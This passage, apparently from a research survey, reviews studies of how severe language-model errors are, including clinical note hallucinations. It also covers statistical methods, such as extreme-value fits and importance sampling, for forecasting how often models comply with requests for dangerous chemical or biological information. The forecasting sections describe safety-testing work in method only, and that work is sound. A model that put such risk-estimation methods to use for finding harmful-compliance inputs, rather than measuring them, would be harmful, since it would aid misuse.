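The correlation changes sign when every model has the same cutoff. It is +0.84 with a cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 with one of 0.5, so by these measures larger models have lighter tails. Wang reports the reversal and offers the explanation that only the most severe errors, not the bulk of them, fall off more slowly in larger models.

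The published counts don't support that explanation. With a cutoff of 2.5, which leaves only substantial errors, the slopes from those counts are 0.60 to 0.64 for five of the six dense models below 10 billion parameters and 0.85 to 1.14 for the eight larger ones. The correlation is still positive, at about +0.7.

Much of the original result seems to come from the choice of cutoffs. Those five small models all had a cutoff of 3, while most of the larger models had lower cutoffs. Raising the cutoff from 2.5 to 3 increases Gemma-3-4B's slope in the earlier set from 0.64 to 0.98, which makes its tail look much lighter.

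Larger models also made fewer severe errors overall, as they did with factual errors on HalluHard. In the earlier set, all eight dense models above 10 billion parameters made errors of severity 3 or more in under 1% of their answers. For the five small models, the share ranged from 1.4% to 6.3%. The comparison is uncertain because the second judge often gave no score to small models' answers. It scored only 95 of about 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini.

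### How reliable the scores are

The judges agreed poorly. Wang measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. The correlation was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. Three human experts who scored the 519 answers agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three.

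The judges were also too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 and found that about a third deserved a 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges scored 11 at 2.5 or higher, and a human rater agreed on only two of these. The absolute rates of severe errors above are therefore probably too high. Comparisons between models may be more reliable, since slopes from human and judge scores ranked 15 models similarly (correlation 0.89). But the human study had only about 35 answers per model, too few for precise slopes, and merging the nine levels into five almost completely changed the ranking.

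The human raters also classified the errors by cause. Among errors with a severity of 0.5 to 1, 71% were failures to recall the right fact and none were inventions. Among the most severe group, which covers scores from 2 to 4, 39% were inventions. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind. But part of this pattern follows from the scale, which defines scores of 3.5 and 4 as invention and has no natural place at the bottom for an invented detail that misled nobody.

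### Errors in medical notes

In medicine, raters can define an error's severity by its consequences. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

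| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Share of errors judged major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 17% |

About one sentence in 155 contained a major hallucination. These were most common in the treatment plan section of the note, and some contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of an individual error, but the 450 notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

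The rates also depended heavily on the set-up. One set-up had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from it. The resulting 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, 30% of the total across all 450 notes. Another set-up, which gave detailed instructions about style and missing information, produced one major hallucination. The group was testing prompts for its own product and measured improvements on the same 25 consultations it used to develop those prompts, so new consultations might produce more errors.

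In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) examined notes that a commercial system drafted by listening to real appointments at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used the system for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them, rating the potential harm of any error from 0 to 5. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the checked notes and omissions in 18%. In 5.3% of the checked notes, at least one error of any kind was rated 4 or 5, meaning it could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

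Hallucinations were again more often severe, with 22% rated 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions. The doctors rated 8 hallucinations at level 1, 10 at level 2, 14 at level 3, 6 at level 4 and 3 at level 5. Because the most common rating was in the middle of the scale, Wang's formula gives a slope of 0.20 with a cutoff of 1 but 0.43 with a cutoff of 3. Reporting the number of errors at each level avoids this dependence on the cutoff.

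Each doctor judged their own appointments, and all were volunteers, so their ratings may differ from those of independent reviewers. The notes were also drafts, and doctors typically changed about 9% of the words, but they left 15% of the 960 notes with editing records unchanged.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. The average doesn't show how many of the errors could have seriously harmed a patient.

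### Forecasting severe errors from mild ones

Seismologists use the frequency of small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones will occur. Wang tried the same with language models, using errors on the two easiest levels of questions to predict the number of errors of severity 3 or more on the two hardest. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. They ranked the models only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.44.

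The average slope was almost the same for easy questions (0.92) and hard ones (0.96). The forecasts failed because harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and the slope on easy questions contains no information about that increase.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers a different kind of near miss, in which a model refuses a harmful request but may still have a small probability of complying. The researchers estimate this probability for each test input, instead of recording only whether one reply was harmful, and then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of inputs increases.

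If $p$ is the probability that an input produces the unwanted output, its score is $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that for the highest scores, the share $S$ of inputs scoring above $\psi$ often follows an approximately straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx c-k\psi$$

The group fits $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Suppose that one input in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest input in 10,000, and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000. The group might therefore be able to forecast these risks from a test of 1,000 inputs that produced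 no harmful replies.

To check the method, the group used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

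The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, because the group usually measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key piece of information, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

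The method assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Suppose one input in 100,000 is of a kind that nearly always causes a failure. A test with 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of these, but a million uses would include about ten. If the test contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the other inputs, and the forecast is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such failures with real prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Wang's forecast failed for a similar reason: the easy questions didn't represent the hard ones.

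They changed the model itself, because no forecasting method can recover information missing from the test inputs. During further training, they repeatedly divided the inputs into a small test set and a large set that stood in for later use, and adjusted the model to make forecasts from the small set to the large one more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The highest risk also fell, partly because they excluded any adjustment that would improve the forecast by making an input riskier.

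### Making rare outputs common enough to measure

Researchers can also use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ in which the rare event is more common than in the real distribution $p$, then correct for this by giving each input $x$ a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose one input in a million causes a particular output. If researchers make those inputs 10,000 times as common, the output occurs once in 100 tries, and each occurrence has a weight of 1/10,000. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/10,000 gives the true rate of one in a million.

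In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a very small model, with one to four layers, would pick a particular token as its top choice when given random strings of tokens. They found the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs, and these were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the event.

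Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The next best method split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent. It turned 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones and did not need any real input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event.

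Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling frequently gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens on the same test. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities before comparing them, which would be impossible in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in 100 million is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and each step is common enough to measure. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety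 team that mainly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

These experiments concern single tokens, while a grossly wrong answer can take many forms. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) extends rare-event methods to whole texts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a given prompt produces a bad reply. The method samples from an altered version of the model that produces such replies more often, then corrects for the alteration. For harmful replies, it matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

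The method also worked for hallucinations in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To forecast the risk from new prompts, they combined their estimates for many prompts with the kind of extreme-value statistics that Jones and colleagues used.
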